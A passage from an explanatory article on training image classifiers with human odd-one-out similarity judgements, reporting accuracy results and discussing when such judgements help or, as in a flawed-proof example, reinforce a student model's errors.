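Accuracy on ordinary classification also improved, rising in 32 of 40 combinations of network and data set when each class had one labelled picture. It rose for every network on tests where the training and test pictures show different subtypes of a class, a setup close to coverage expansion. On natural pictures that networks often misclassify, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. No reported test used training data in which a spurious feature predicted every label, so the results don't show whether the method would stop a student from sorting birds by background.

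The procedure is itself a case of weak supervision. People made choices about 1,854 objects, with one picture of each, and the surrogate extends those choices to all of ImageNet. It predicted 61.7% of people's choices on test data, against an estimated ceiling of 66.7%, so it is a good substitute for people on familiar pictures. Any systematic error it makes on other pictures passes to every network trained on its labels.

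### When people can't judge the similarity

A single measure of similarity can't suit every task. Two film reviews may share a genre but express opposite opinions, and an odd-one-out choice doesn't show whether the person was comparing genre or opinion. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore context, that judgements may vary between people and cultures, and that perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable.

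Human similarity is a sensible target when people can recognise the true classes but don't have time to label every input. Most people know that a lizard is an animal, even if they have labelled only dogs. The developer also doesn't need to know in advance which spurious feature the student uses.

Training on human similarity judgements can do harm when people can't see what separates the classes. Someone who misses the false step in the textbook proof for √8 would probably group it with the textbook proof for √3 and pick a muddled but valid proof as the odd one out. Training on that choice would bring the √8 proof closer to the √3 proof and move the muddled proof away from both, which strengthens the link that makes the student accept the √8 proof. More judgements from people who miss the step would strengthen it further. A mathematician who checks each step would instead group the two valid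 proofs together.
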